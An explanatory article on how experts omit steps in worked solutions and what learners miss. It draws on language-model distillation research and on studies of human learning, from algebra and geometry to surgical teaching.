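# Expert demonstrations that skip steps and what learners imitating them miss

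## How models learn from demonstrations, and how a step gets lost

People often learn to solve problems by studying solutions that experts have written, and developers train language models in much the same way. A demonstration is a worked solution, or the record of a performance, that a learner imitates. Experts tend to leave steps out of their demonstrations, partly because of automaticity, which means that a practised skill runs without conscious attention, so the expert no longer notices taking the step. Educational psychologists have studied how these gaps affect students, and machine-learning researchers now ask whether a model that imitates expert text misses the same steps.

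An expert asked for the last digit of 7^2026 might answer in one line: the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat every 4, and 2026 leaves remainder 2, so the answer is 9.

A fuller solution starts by finding the pattern in the last digits of the powers of 7. The first power ends in 7. Multiplying by 7 gives 49, which ends in 9; 9 × 7 = 63 gives a 3, and 3 × 7 = 21 gives a 1. Since 1 × 7 = 7, the last digits then repeat in the four-digit cycle 7, 9, 3, 1. Because 2026 = 4 × 506 + 2, the 2026th power ends in the same digit as the second power, which is 9.

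A learner who already knows how to build the list can reconstruct it from the one-line version and loses nothing. Anyone else sees three assertions and must guess what connects them. One natural guess is that the 9 comes from raising 7 to the remainder, since 7² = 49. That rule gives the right answer here but fails on 2^2028, where the remainder is 0. It gives 2⁰ = 1, but the last digits of the powers of 2 cycle through 2, 4, 8, 6, and the correct digit is 6. The fuller solution includes the list, so a learner can see that a remainder of 0 corresponds to the last entry.

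### Training on a teacher's text

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Earlier researchers trained models on annotated or synthetic examples to produce such intermediate steps, but *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that large models could produce them with only a suitable prompt. A reasoning trace is a recorded chain of thought, including any false starts, and it can serve as a demonstration for another model.

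In distillation, one model, the teacher, produces the demonstrations, and another, the student, trains on them. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the usual procedure in two stages. The teacher writes a chain of thought and an answer for each question, and the developers discard every example whose answer is wrong. The student then trains on the rest. This filter checks only the final answer, so the one-line solution to the last-digit problem passes as easily as the full one.

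The second stage is supervised fine-tuning, further training that raises the probability the student gives to each token of the demonstration. The quantity it minimises is

loss = − Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the demonstration. With natural logarithms, a token to which the student already gives probability 1 adds nothing, a token at 0.5 adds 0.69, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. The "earlier tokens" are the demonstration's own, whatever the student would have written in their place. The same formula applies whether a person or a model wrote the text.

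In a richer form of distillation, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that these probabilities carry more information than the single token the teacher chose. Kajitsuka and colleagues note that most chain-of-thought distillation doesn't use them, since companies often keep them private and different model families divide text into tokens differently. The probabilities would be little help with an omitted step anyway, because after the words "repeat every", a good teacher puts nearly all its probability on 4, which doesn't show the student how to find the 4.

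### What an omitted step does to the loss

The table shows invented probabilities for a student before training on the last-digit problem. The probabilities cover only the numbers in each solution.

| Number to predict | One-line solution: p | −log p | Full solution: p | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (first in the list) | absent | | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 9 | absent | | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 3 | absent | | 0.96 | 0.04 |
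| 1 | absent | | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 4 (length of the cycle) | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 506 (quotient) | absent | | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 2 (remainder) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 9 (answer) | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 3.00 | | 0.32 |

The full solution has more numbers to predict but a much smaller loss, because each number follows from something a line or two above by a single multiplication, count or division. In the one-line version, the student must produce the 4 straight from the question, either by working through the cycle internally or by guessing. Multiplying the probabilities gives this student a 5% chance of writing every number in the short solution correctly, and about a 73% chance for the full solution.

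Training then updates the student towards each token in proportion to how unlikely the student was to write it, according to *On-Policy Distillation*, an explainer from the AI company Thinking Machines. A few improbable tokens can therefore make up a large part of the training signal. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), inserted hints made up 3.5 to 4.6% of the training tokens but accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of the initial loss. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) plots the student's average log-probability on single maths problems. In the first sentences of a corrected approach, it was 1.2 to 1.7 lower than in the later text, which made a typical token roughly three to five times less probable. Neither measurement concerns omitted steps, but they make it plausible that a jump would also weigh heavily in training.

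The loss falls by the same amount however the student comes to predict the 4. The student might learn to work through the cycle internally, or it might just learn that 4 is the number that follows "last digit" and "repeat every". That shortcut works for last digits, because every such cycle has length 1, 2 or 4. It fails for the remainder when 3^2026 is divided by 7, where the cycle 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1 has six entries.

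In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much training data small models, trained from scratch, need to learn to work through steps they aren't allowed to write down. The models learned facts about 500 invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and then had to name, for example, the teacher of Jennifer's instructor. Questions that chained two facts needed about 20,000 training examples. Compared with those, three-fact questions needed ten times as many examples and four-fact questions a hundred times as many. The data requirement grew because longer chains allow more combinations of relations. When the first two relations were always the same, four-fact questions needed no more data than two-fact ones. The models found the intermediate people in successive layers, which are the stages of computation between reading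 a text and predicting the next token, so longer chains also needed models with more layers.

Increasing a model's size alone is a slow way to improve its ability to work through steps without writing them down. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models three people's birth years, stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the year of one of the others. Guessing scores 33.3%. After pretraining on a trillion tokens of ordinary text, most models of up to 8 billion parameters stayed close to that score, and only the 8-billion-parameter transformers (the standard design) reached about 50%. The newest models do much better. In the informal test *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered questions of roughly four or five steps without writing anything down, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol managed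 two or three. So whether a step skipped in a demonstration leaves a gap depends on the learner.

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) suggest why small steps are easier. Training text tends to mention closely related things together and distant things apart. For example, 9 × 7 = 63 appears often in a corpus, while 7^2026 hardly ever does. They proved that, for a simple chain of variables, a model trained on such local samples estimates the relationship between distant variables with less bias when it goes through the variables in between. In their experiments, intermediate steps helped only when the training data had this local structure, so writing more steps does not in itself help.

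### Leaving the teacher's path

A policy is the rule that picks the next action, which here is the next token. Supervised fine-tuning is off-policy when the student learns from text it didn't produce. In on-policy training, the student produces the text, and a teacher or an automatic check scores it. Thinking Machines compares off-policy training to watching a grandmaster play chess. The moves are excellent, but a novice will rarely reach the positions in which they occur.

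Suppose the student, solving a new problem alone, writes "repeat every 6" where the teacher would have written 4. Every demonstration it trained on continues from a correct number, so its next step is more likely to be wrong too. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that training on fixed expert text does not teach a model to recover from its own mistakes.

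Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that if a learner errs with probability ε per step in the situations its expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps once it acts on its own. The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can come at any of T steps, and in the worst case every step after it is wrong too. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a learner that recovers after each mistake would make 0.1 mistakes on average, while one that never recovers would make about 5.

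Their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reached, adds those answers to the training data and repeats. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models, with the teacher scoring each token of the student's own attempt, and relies on a teacher that can recover from a bad start. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead when it has to continue from a student's error, and *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) accordingly treats on-policy and off-policy distillation as each having an exposure problem.

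The quadratic figure is a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a learner trained with the logarithmic loss, which fine-tuning uses, does not necessarily need more demonstrations when the demonstrations are longer. Two central conditions are that the total reward stays bounded, as it does when a maths answer earns a single mark at the end, and that the learner belongs to a class of models able to reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. Omitted steps put the second condition in doubt, because a small student that cannot get directly from the question to the 4 cannot reproduce a teacher that does, however many examples it sees.

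### Four things a demonstration can lack

Real training data also skips small intermediate steps like the list 7, 9, 3, 1. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls these gaps "thought leaps" and gives an example from a problem about how many throws of two eight-sided dice guarantee a repeated total. The solution states that totals run from 2 to 16, then goes straight to the answer, 15 + 1 = 16, without counting the totals to get the 15. When the researchers deliberately deleted steps from training solutions, accuracy fell.

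A solution can also spell out every step and still omit the search that found it. The full answer to the last-digit problem leaves out why anyone would think of listing last digits, and the ten minutes someone might spend multiplying out 7⁵ and 7⁶ before giving up. Students who learn from clean solutions may never see a mistake corrected. Allen-Zhu reports from earlier work that a model pretrained only on error-free maths solutions had not learned to correct errors, and that later fine-tuning did not teach it this skill unless the fine-tuning ran about as long as pretraining.

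The demonstrator may also have knowledge that the learner will not have, such as a theorem or the answer key. A demonstrator who has seen that the answer is 9 can write any argument that arrives at 9. Song and Zheng call such information "privileged", and some training methods deliberately give it to a teacher. *CV-OPD* (2026) cites findings that access to reference solutions can leak answers into the training signal and encourage shortcut-like rationalisation.

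Finally, a demonstration may be complete and honest but in a form this learner cannot follow. Another solution to the same problem is 7² ≡ −1 (mod 10), so 7^2026 = (7²)^1013 ≡ (−1)^1013 = −1 ≡ 9. This has no gap for a reader who knows congruences, but it is nearly useless to anyone else, and adding more lines in the same notation would not help. The corresponding concern in distillation is the capacity gap, the finding that a student sometimes learns less from a much stronger teacher than from a weaker one. Kajitsuka and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in size or reasoning style, though it was not consistently the dominant effect in their tests under realistic conditions.

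Researchers disagree about which of these absences matters for language models. One view is that missing intermediate steps cause the harm, and that filling them in repairs the data. Another is that polished solutions fail because they leave out the search, so students need to see wrong turns and recoveries. A third is that the result depends mainly on how well the demonstration fits the learner, so the same text can help one student and hurt another. A fourth is that the content of the steps matters little, and that students mostly learn the overall form of a reasoned answer.

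## Why experts leave steps out, and how many

Experts leave steps out of their demonstrations for two main reasons. Sometimes a step has become so automatic that the expert can't report it. Other times the expert could easily state the step, but overestimates the learner and assumes it goes without saying. Psychologists have studied both with puzzles, algebra and geometry, and a few researchers have filmed surgeons as they taught, to count how much they left unsaid.

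### How practice removes steps

A beginner solving 3x + 5 = 20 subtracts 5 from both sides, writes 3x = 15, divides by 3 and gets x = 5. Someone who has solved hundreds of such equations may write x = 5 without writing 3x = 15 first.

Psychologists describe this change as a move from declarative knowledge (facts a person can state) to procedural knowledge (the ability to perform a task). Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) explain in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* that people hold declarative knowledge in conscious working memory, while a practised procedure runs much faster and outside awareness. Experts therefore lose access to some of the decisions they make while performing the skill.

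The psychologist John Anderson built this idea into a series of computer models of the mind known as ACT. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) briefly describes the mechanism. A beginner holds the instructions for a task as facts and interprets them with general-purpose rules, which is slow. After practice, a process called knowledge compilation creates a new rule that links a condition directly to an action, so the solver no longer has to interpret the instructions. Another model, Soar, turns several steps into a single rule. For the equation above, the merged rule might be "take the constant from the right-hand side and divide by the number in front of x". A solver who uses this rule never thinks of the line 3x = 15.

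An expert who leaves out a line may still be doing that step mentally. Blessing and Anderson (1996) studied how people learn to skip steps, using a task modelled on algebra and analysing what participants said as they worked. *The Effect of Einstellung on Compositional Processes* (Blessing and Dronek, 2006) describes two kinds of skipping distinguished in that work. In overt skipping, the solver stops writing a step but still carries it out mentally. With more practice, the solver may stop performing the step, which is called covert skipping. The 1996 participants also improved in sudden jumps, which Taatgen and Wallach take as possible evidence that people were acquiring new rules. According to Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), another sign of this change is that people stop looking at worked examples and stop mentioning them when they think aloud.

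Blessing and Dronek then tested whether people who skip a line on paper also skip it mentally. They taught 26 undergraduates an algebra-like game in which a typical solution took three lines of symbols. Half the students had to leave out the middle line from the start, while the others wrote it for the first 48 of 96 problems. At four points, the students saw 54 pairs of lines and judged whether the second line followed from the first. Half the pairs had a line missing between them, and a student who had merged the two steps should judge those pairs quickly. The students who had first written the middle line showed a growing lag on these pairs, which was statistically significant by the end. Blessing and Dronek concluded that these students were still doing the middle step in their heads. People may keep performing small steps they already do well because merging them would save too little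 effort.

Ninety-six problems is very little practice compared with a professional's career, so the result is weak evidence of how often real experts merge steps. It does show that two authors can omit the same line for different reasons. One has just done the step and could write it down from memory, while the other would have to work it out again.

### Seeing several steps at once

Experts also skip steps because they perceive a situation in larger chunks, which are familiar groups of items that a person remembers and handles as one. The best-known evidence comes from a chess experiment described in the National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000). A master, a strong amateur and a novice each looked at a mid-game position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it. On the first attempt the master placed 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the novice 4. When the experimenters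 scattered the pieces at random, each player placed only two or three correctly. The master's advantage therefore came from recognising familiar arrangements, with no sign of a better memory in general. Electronics technicians show a similar advantage with circuit diagrams, because they can remember a group of components as "an amplifier" and fill in the parts from what they know of amplifiers.

The chess researcher Adriaan de Groot argued that experts come to see directly what they once had to infer. If that's right, an expert who thinks aloud may leave out an inference because they no longer make it.

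*Perceptual Chunks in Geometry Problem Solving* (Koedinger and Anderson, 1989) describes an expert skipping steps in a geometry proof. The problem gives a triangle ABC with a point D on side AC. Angle ADB is a right angle, BD bisects angle ABC, and the task is to prove that D is the midpoint of AC. A full proof takes seven steps. The expert read the first fact, remarked that the lines were "perpendicular on both sides", read the second fact and announced that he was done. This took 13 seconds, and he hadn't yet looked at what he was supposed to prove. He had recognised two congruent triangles with a shared side, and he knew that all their corresponding sides and angles were equal, so he could prove whatever the problem asked for.

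The study covered five skilled people: two mathematics graduate students, two psychology researchers with long experience of geometry, and a high-school teacher. Across 12 recorded solutions, they did not mention 65 of the 97 proof steps while planning. Eight of the recordings came from one person, so the total depends heavily on that person's habits.

Koedinger and Anderson also wrote a computer model that plans with a stock of familiar diagrams, each stored with the facts that come with it. It correctly predicted whether the expert would mention or skip a step in 80 of the 97 cases. They estimated that, for one of the harder problems, searching through individual geometry rules would mean visiting more than a million states, while searching through familiar diagrams would mean visiting at most eight. They argued in *Abstract planning and perceptual chunks* (1990) that the same diagrams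 help explain why experts remember the state of a problem so well.

Koedinger and Anderson concluded from these findings that the experts had learned to see diagrams differently. The findings fit poorly with the idea that experts build big steps by merging small ones. Merging should apply to any consecutive steps, but the experts skipped particular kinds of step and kept others. They also could not always fill in the skipped steps immediately when explaining the proof. If they had merged small steps, they should still have been able to recall them, since writing a proof requires them. An expert asked to include the missing steps in a demonstration may therefore have to work them out.

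When the experts moved from planning to explaining, they supplied the skipped steps that the rules of geometry require, so a reader of the finished proof would find all seven. But the reader would not see that the expert knew the proof would work from a glance at two matching triangles.

### Counting what surgeons leave out

Surgery is a better place to test what experts omit when they teach, because a procedure has a definite sequence and a forgotten step can harm someone. Researchers in surgery rely on cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews that draws out decisions experts make but do not mention. In the version Sullivan and colleagues used, the interviewer reviewed a film of the surgeon at work and asked about the decisions behind each part.

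Researchers filmed three colorectal surgeons, all with a reputation as outstanding teachers, teaching a colonoscopy to residents who were new to the procedure. They told the surgeons to think out loud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards each surgeon could add anything they had missed. The researchers then interviewed the surgeons and used the answers to list 26 essential steps and 16 decisions. While teaching, the surgeons had mentioned 61%, 46% and 50% of the steps, explained how to carry out only 50%, 30% and 26% of them, and described 43%, 25% and 38% of the decisions.

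*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure in which a surgeon opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it, then interviewed them and three more surgeons. They created a "gold standard" list of 46 items and used it to check what each expert had said while teaching.

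| Kind of knowledge | Items on the list | Average share omitted while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions: what to do | 27 | 51% |
| Actions: how to do it | 27 | 87% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

Across clinical knowledge, actions and decisions, the average expert left out about 28 of the 46 items, or 60%. Experts omitted the smallest share of actions, perhaps because it is natural to name an action while performing it. A resident in the room could also pick up some of what the surgeon didn't say by watching the surgeon's hands. Decisions are harder to see, and someone who has only a transcript can't see the actions or the decisions.

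The interviews give a rough idea of why the items were missing. The experts described an average of 20 of the 46 items without help, and 31 when the interviewer asked questions. They could therefore recall the 11 extra items but hadn't thought to mention them. The other 15 never came up. Some may have been too automatic to report, while others may be steps that a particular surgeon does differently or considers unnecessary.

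That uncertainty comes from how researchers build such lists. Sullivan and colleagues found no established standard for colonoscopy, so they relied on the same three surgeons they were testing, and they acknowledge that other experts might have produced different results. They also had only one interviewer, so nobody checked whether a second would have classified the answers the same way. When the list comes from other surgeons, a step can count as omitted just because a colleague performs it. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general pattern that careful teachers in both studies left out roughly half of the steps and more than half of the decisions.

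Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) compared ways of getting experts to describe a procedure in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*. Ten trauma surgeons explained how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the leg. Four described it from memory, and five used instruments and visual aids. One surgeon, chosen at random, was interviewed using cognitive task analysis, and an eleventh surgeon approved the resulting description. It was about 70% more complete and accurate than the others. The surgeons who were not interviewed this way omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. However, because only one surgeon was interviewed, the comparison cannot separate the benefit of the method from that surgeon's talent for explaining.

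Cognitive task analysis also takes a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on their colonoscopy interviews, and they cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise. Collecting thousands of demonstrations of this quality would take an enormous amount of work.

### Misjudging the learner

An expert who remembers every step still has to decide which ones the learner needs. The expert blind spot is a failure to see what novices find difficult because of one's own knowledge. Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001), in *Expert Blind Spot*, illustrate it with school algebra. For example, if four tickets and a 6-dollar booking fee cost 50 dollars in total, finding the price of one ticket takes the same calculation as solving 4x + 6 = 50. Many mathematically trained people expect the equation to be easier for students, because they think a student has to translate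 the story into symbols before solving it.

In the classes these researchers cite, however, students found word problems easier than equations. Two groups of ninth graders (76 and 171 students) who had finished a year of algebra solved over half of the word problems but less than 30% of the equations. The researchers compared these results with how 105 teachers ranked the types of problem from easiest to hardest. The middle-school teachers' ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the students' results, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was zero for the high-school teachers, who had studied more mathematics.

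High-school teachers also teach older students, which might account for some of the difference. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, avoided this problem by studying 48 people who had not yet started teaching. Whatever they planned to teach, those with more advanced mathematical education were more likely to believe that students must master equations before they can solve story problems. The belief has a reasonable basis. Koedinger, Alibali and Nathan (2008), in *Trade-Offs Between Grounded and Abstract Representations*, describe symbols as concise and easy to manipulate, though far removed from anything physical. But the experts wrongly assume that beginners can already benefit from symbols.

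In a related bias, the curse of knowledge, people who know something overestimate how many others know it too. Pamela Hinds applied the idea to skills in 1999 and called the result the curse of expertise. According to a summary by the training company OpenSesame, she found that experts underestimated how long beginners would need for a task, and that greater expertise made the error worse. Hinds asked the experts to recall how they had learned the task and gave them a list of common beginner problems, but OpenSesame reports that neither helped.

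Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, conclude that this bias arises because people who have learned an answer no longer struggle with the question, and so lose a useful clue that it is hard. Psychologists often explain the bias instead by saying that people cannot set aside what they know. In the paper's first experiment, 131 students went through the same 40 trivia questions three times, each time answering them, seeing the correct answers and estimating what percentage of other people would know each one. The researchers compared these estimates with the scores of 100 people who had not studied the answers. With each round the students knew more, but their estimates became less accurate and they got worse at telling easy questions from hard ones. They also relied less on their own experience as they learned, whereas projecting their own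 knowledge onto others should have made them rely on it too heavily.

These biases and automaticity can produce the same gap in a written solution. In the last-digit problem, one expert might omit the list 7, 9, 3, 1 because the cycle comes to mind without any multiplication. Another might work through the list but leave it out, assuming every reader knows it. A third might replace it with congruences, believing they are simpler. An interviewer can help the first expert recover the missing step. The other two know the step but lack information about the reader, which they could get by watching students attempt the problem.

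### Whether experts can report their own thinking

Cognitive task analysis assumes that experts can describe what they do if someone asks the right questions. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi doubted that they always can. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a face without being able to say how. What he called tacit knowledge may never have existed as a list of instructions, unlike the algebra student's skill, which began as rules in a textbook.

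People can acquire tacit knowledge even in a task that seems to require deliberate reasoning. In *Implicit Learning in Problem Solving*, Reber and Kotovsky (1997) were surprised to find that people learned to solve a puzzle called Balls and Boxes through a largely unconscious process. If an interviewer asked these people for their method, they would have to describe something they had never put into words.

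A more serious worry is that people may give an answer anyway. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot directly observe the causes of their own behaviour and give a plausible explanation instead. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone who was asked whether position had influenced them said it had not.

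K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that how accurately people report their thinking depends on what the researcher asks for. In their account, people can accurately report the thoughts they are currently attending to, so thinking aloud while solving a problem provides good evidence. Explanations given afterwards are less reliable, because the person has to reconstruct what happened and may guess. Koedinger and Anderson followed this advice by recording their geometry experts as they worked.

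Both sides of the dispute, including Ericsson and Simon, accept that people can report little about steps they perform automatically. Nathan and colleagues cite Ericsson and Simon's work for the finding that experts are less likely than novices to remember their own thought processes, since novices work deliberately and one step at a time. Thinking aloud is therefore least complete for experts, whose demonstrations are usually most in demand.

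The surgical interviews fall between the two methods. The surgeons thought aloud while teaching, but many of the missing steps emerged only later, when an interviewer asked about them. Some of those answers could be plausible accounts of what a surgeon ought to have been thinking. Interviewing several surgeons helps guard against one person's invention, but less so against an explanation they all learned from the same textbook. Such an explanation might still help a learner, since it can be sound advice even when it doesn't accurately describe what the surgeon did.

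### Language models that imitate novices

Language models train on large amounts of polished expert writing, so they may have difficulty producing the hesitant reasoning of a beginner. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) tested this with recordings of 10 university students who talked through chemistry problems while using tutoring software. The recordings contained 630 remarks, each followed by an attempt at a step that the software marked right or wrong. The researchers asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. They gave it the previous remark, either alone or with the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

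The model's remarks had little in common with the students'. They scored 0.16 with the short context and 0.19 with the long one on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a near-perfect match. They were also longer than the students' remarks and followed much more closely from what came before. When one student said only "Two atoms", the model responded with a formula and a solution in several steps. The extra context doubled the difference in coherence between model and student, from 0.22 to 0.44 on the same kind of scale.

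GPT-4.1 also overestimated how often students would succeed. When asked for the probability that a student would get the next step right, it gave an average of 69% with the short context and 83% with the long one, but students succeeded about 36% of the time. When it had to answer simply right or wrong with the short context, it predicted success in 42% of cases, which is close to the true rate. But it was still poor at identifying which steps would succeed, and only 54% of these right-or-wrong judgments were correct. A smaller open model, WizardLM-2-7B, showed the same general pattern of excessive coherence and confidence.

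Borchers and colleagues compare this behaviour to the expert blind spot, although the models did not skip intermediate steps. They wrote more steps than the students but left out the doubts, misconceptions and half-formed ideas. The test was also fairly easy to fail, because the prompts told the models to act as novices without describing how novices talk, and the students themselves reported moderate experience with this kind of chemistry.

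Borchers and colleagues suggest that the models write this way because their training data consists largely of expert solutions, but they did not compare models trained on different data. Developers also train models to give answers that people rate highly, which could produce the same fluency and completeness. Borchers and colleagues propose fine-tuning models on real think-aloud recordings. If the same model then began to hesitate and make mistakes as students do, their explanation would have much stronger support.

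## What human learners do with incomplete examples

Beginners usually learn more from a mix of solved problems and practice than from practice alone. Psychologists call this the worked-example effect. A worked example shows a problem, the steps to solve it and the answer. Researchers first established the effect with well-structured material such as algebra, as Renkl (2023) notes in *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content*.

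John Sweller and Graham Cooper reported a series of algebra experiments in their 1985 paper *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving*. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper, students who had studied examples took about half as long to solve similar problems as students who had spent the same time practising, and made a fifth as many errors. The advantage did not seem to extend to problems that differed even modestly from the examples.

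Renkl, Atkinson and Maier (2000) point out in *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* that students in Sweller's example groups usually studied an example and then solved a similar problem. Later work suggests that this mixture also works better than studying examples alone.

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. Studies that used only correct examples found larger benefits than studies that included incorrect ones. This is mild evidence against the idea that learners need to see wrong turns, although an example of a mistake differs from a record of someone searching for a solution.

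Sweller's explanation became known as cognitive load theory. Working memory can hold only a few items at once, and a beginner solving an equation has to keep track of the goal, the current line and the possible next moves. That leaves little capacity for noticing that the same two moves always solve equations of this form. A worked example removes the need to search for the next move, so the beginner can attend to the pattern. If this account is right, omitting a step brings back some of the search, because the reader must work out how one line leads to the next.

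### Students who explain the missing steps

Even textbook examples leave a lot unsaid. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) studied how students handled three examples from a standard physics textbook. In one, a block hangs from three strings that meet at a knot, and the reader has to find the forces in the strings. The solution treats the knot as "the body" without explaining why. The reason is that all three strings pull on the knot, which is at rest, so the forces on it must add up to zero.

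The eight students in the study had never taken college physics. They read the textbook chapters until they could answer questions about them, then went through the examples line by line while thinking aloud. Afterwards they solved 19 problems, and the researchers divided them into two groups of four by their scores. The stronger group averaged 82% and the weaker group 46%.

| Average per student | Stronger group | Weaker group |
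|---|---|---|
| Parts of Newton's laws stated before the examples (of 12) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Minutes spent on each example | 13 | 7.4 |
| Explanations of the physics, per example | 15.9 | 4.3 |
| Remarks about not understanding, per example | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| New parts of Newton's laws stated while studying | 3.0 | 0.25 |

The stronger students filled the gaps themselves. For example, when the solution stated that the body remains at rest, a student might add that the forces must therefore cancel. Psychologists call such a comment a self-explanation, which *The Content of Physics Self-Explanations* defines as a remark that adds relevant information beyond what that line of the example states. Students deduce some of these remarks from what they already know.

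The weaker students seem to have had much of the knowledge they needed, since both groups could state the same amount of Newton's laws beforehand. Their main problem was that they didn't notice something was missing. At the line about the knot, three of the four stronger students indicated that they didn't understand, and none of the weaker students did. When the stronger students said they didn't understand something, they went on to explain it about 85% of the time.

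Skipped steps therefore do the most harm to learners who can't fill them in, either because they lack the knowledge or because they don't realise anything is missing. In the last-digit problem, a reader who wonders why the digits repeat every 4 may work out the list 7, 9, 3, 1, but one who accepts the 4 without question will feel they have understood the solution.

This hurt the weaker students later, when they were solving problems. They reread an example 4.1 times per problem, compared with 0.6 for the stronger students. They read about 13 lines at a time, apparently looking for an equation to copy, while the stronger students usually looked up a single line to check something.

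The study had only eight students, so it can't establish that self-explanation caused the better scores. The researchers grouped the students by score afterwards, and the stronger students may have differed in ability or motivation. The stronger students also ended up with information that the weaker ones never had, so perhaps anyone would have done as well if a teacher had supplied the same explanations. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* describes an experiment designed to separate these possibilities. Its preliminary results favoured students who produced their own explanations over students who received them.

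If that result holds, writing the missing steps into an example may help less than getting students to work them out. But asking students to do so doesn't reliably work. Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less when they came with prompts to self-explain. A prompt gives students a reason to look for a gap, but they may still lack the knowledge to fill it.

### Learning from experts and from beginners

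An expert's instructions may suit a novice less well than those of someone who has just learned the task. Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) tested this with electronic circuits in *Bothered by Abstraction*. They first asked experts and beginners to write or give instructions for a wiring task. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. For instance, an expert might talk about completing a circuit, where a beginner would name the two points to connect.

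In a second study, novices learned the task from either an expert or a beginner. Those taught by beginners did better on that task and reported fewer problems with the instructions, but those taught by experts did better on a different task with circuits. Hinds and colleagues suggest that the experts' abstract concepts helped novices transfer what they had learned.

So the experts had left out concrete details that novices needed at once, while the beginners had left out general ideas that became useful later. The same trade-off appears in the last-digit problem. A novice who learns to list the digits 7, 9, 3, 1 can soon find the last digit of other powers. The solution with congruences is harder to follow, but a student who masters it has a method for finding remainders after division by any number.

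This result complicates the idea of the expert blind spot. A test on the taught task alone would have shown only the disadvantage of the experts' teaching. Replacing experts with beginners, or rewriting expert demonstrations in simpler terms, could therefore improve immediate performance while removing a benefit that such a test would miss.

### When extra steps stop helping

Detailed guidance that helps novices can hinder more advanced learners, even on the task at hand. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues reviewed evidence for this effect, called expertise reversal, in 2003. A student who already knows the cycle of last digits gains nothing from reading the multiplications again, and has to use attention to match them with what they know.

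*One Size Doesn't Fit All*, from Learning and the Brain, summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by about 0.51 standard deviations, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less, by about 0.43. This reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. "Support" covers many kinds of help, so the figures don't isolate the effect of adding steps to a solution.

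A teacher can remove steps from examples as the learner improves, which psychologists call fading. Renkl and colleagues tested it in two ninth-grade physics classes in Germany. Each class worked through four problems about the cost of running electrical devices, each with a three-step solution. The fading class saw a complete example, then one without its last step, then one without its last two, and finally a problem with no steps. The other class alternated between complete examples and unsolved problems. Both classes therefore had to supply 6 of the 12 steps themselves.

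On new problems with the same structure, the fading class scored 79% and the other class 62%. Among 54 university students solving probability problems, the fading group scored 54% and the other group 44%. This time the researchers assigned students at random and removed the first steps before the later ones. The school result alone would be weak, since the teacher was one of the researchers and knew what the team hoped to find.

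Fading didn't clearly help learners solve problems that had a different structure from the examples. The fading group was ahead in the school experiment, 36% to 21%, and behind in the university experiment, 39% to 43%, but neither difference was statistically significant. To improve performance on such problems, *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill, 2003) combined fading with prompts that asked learners to identify the principle behind each step.

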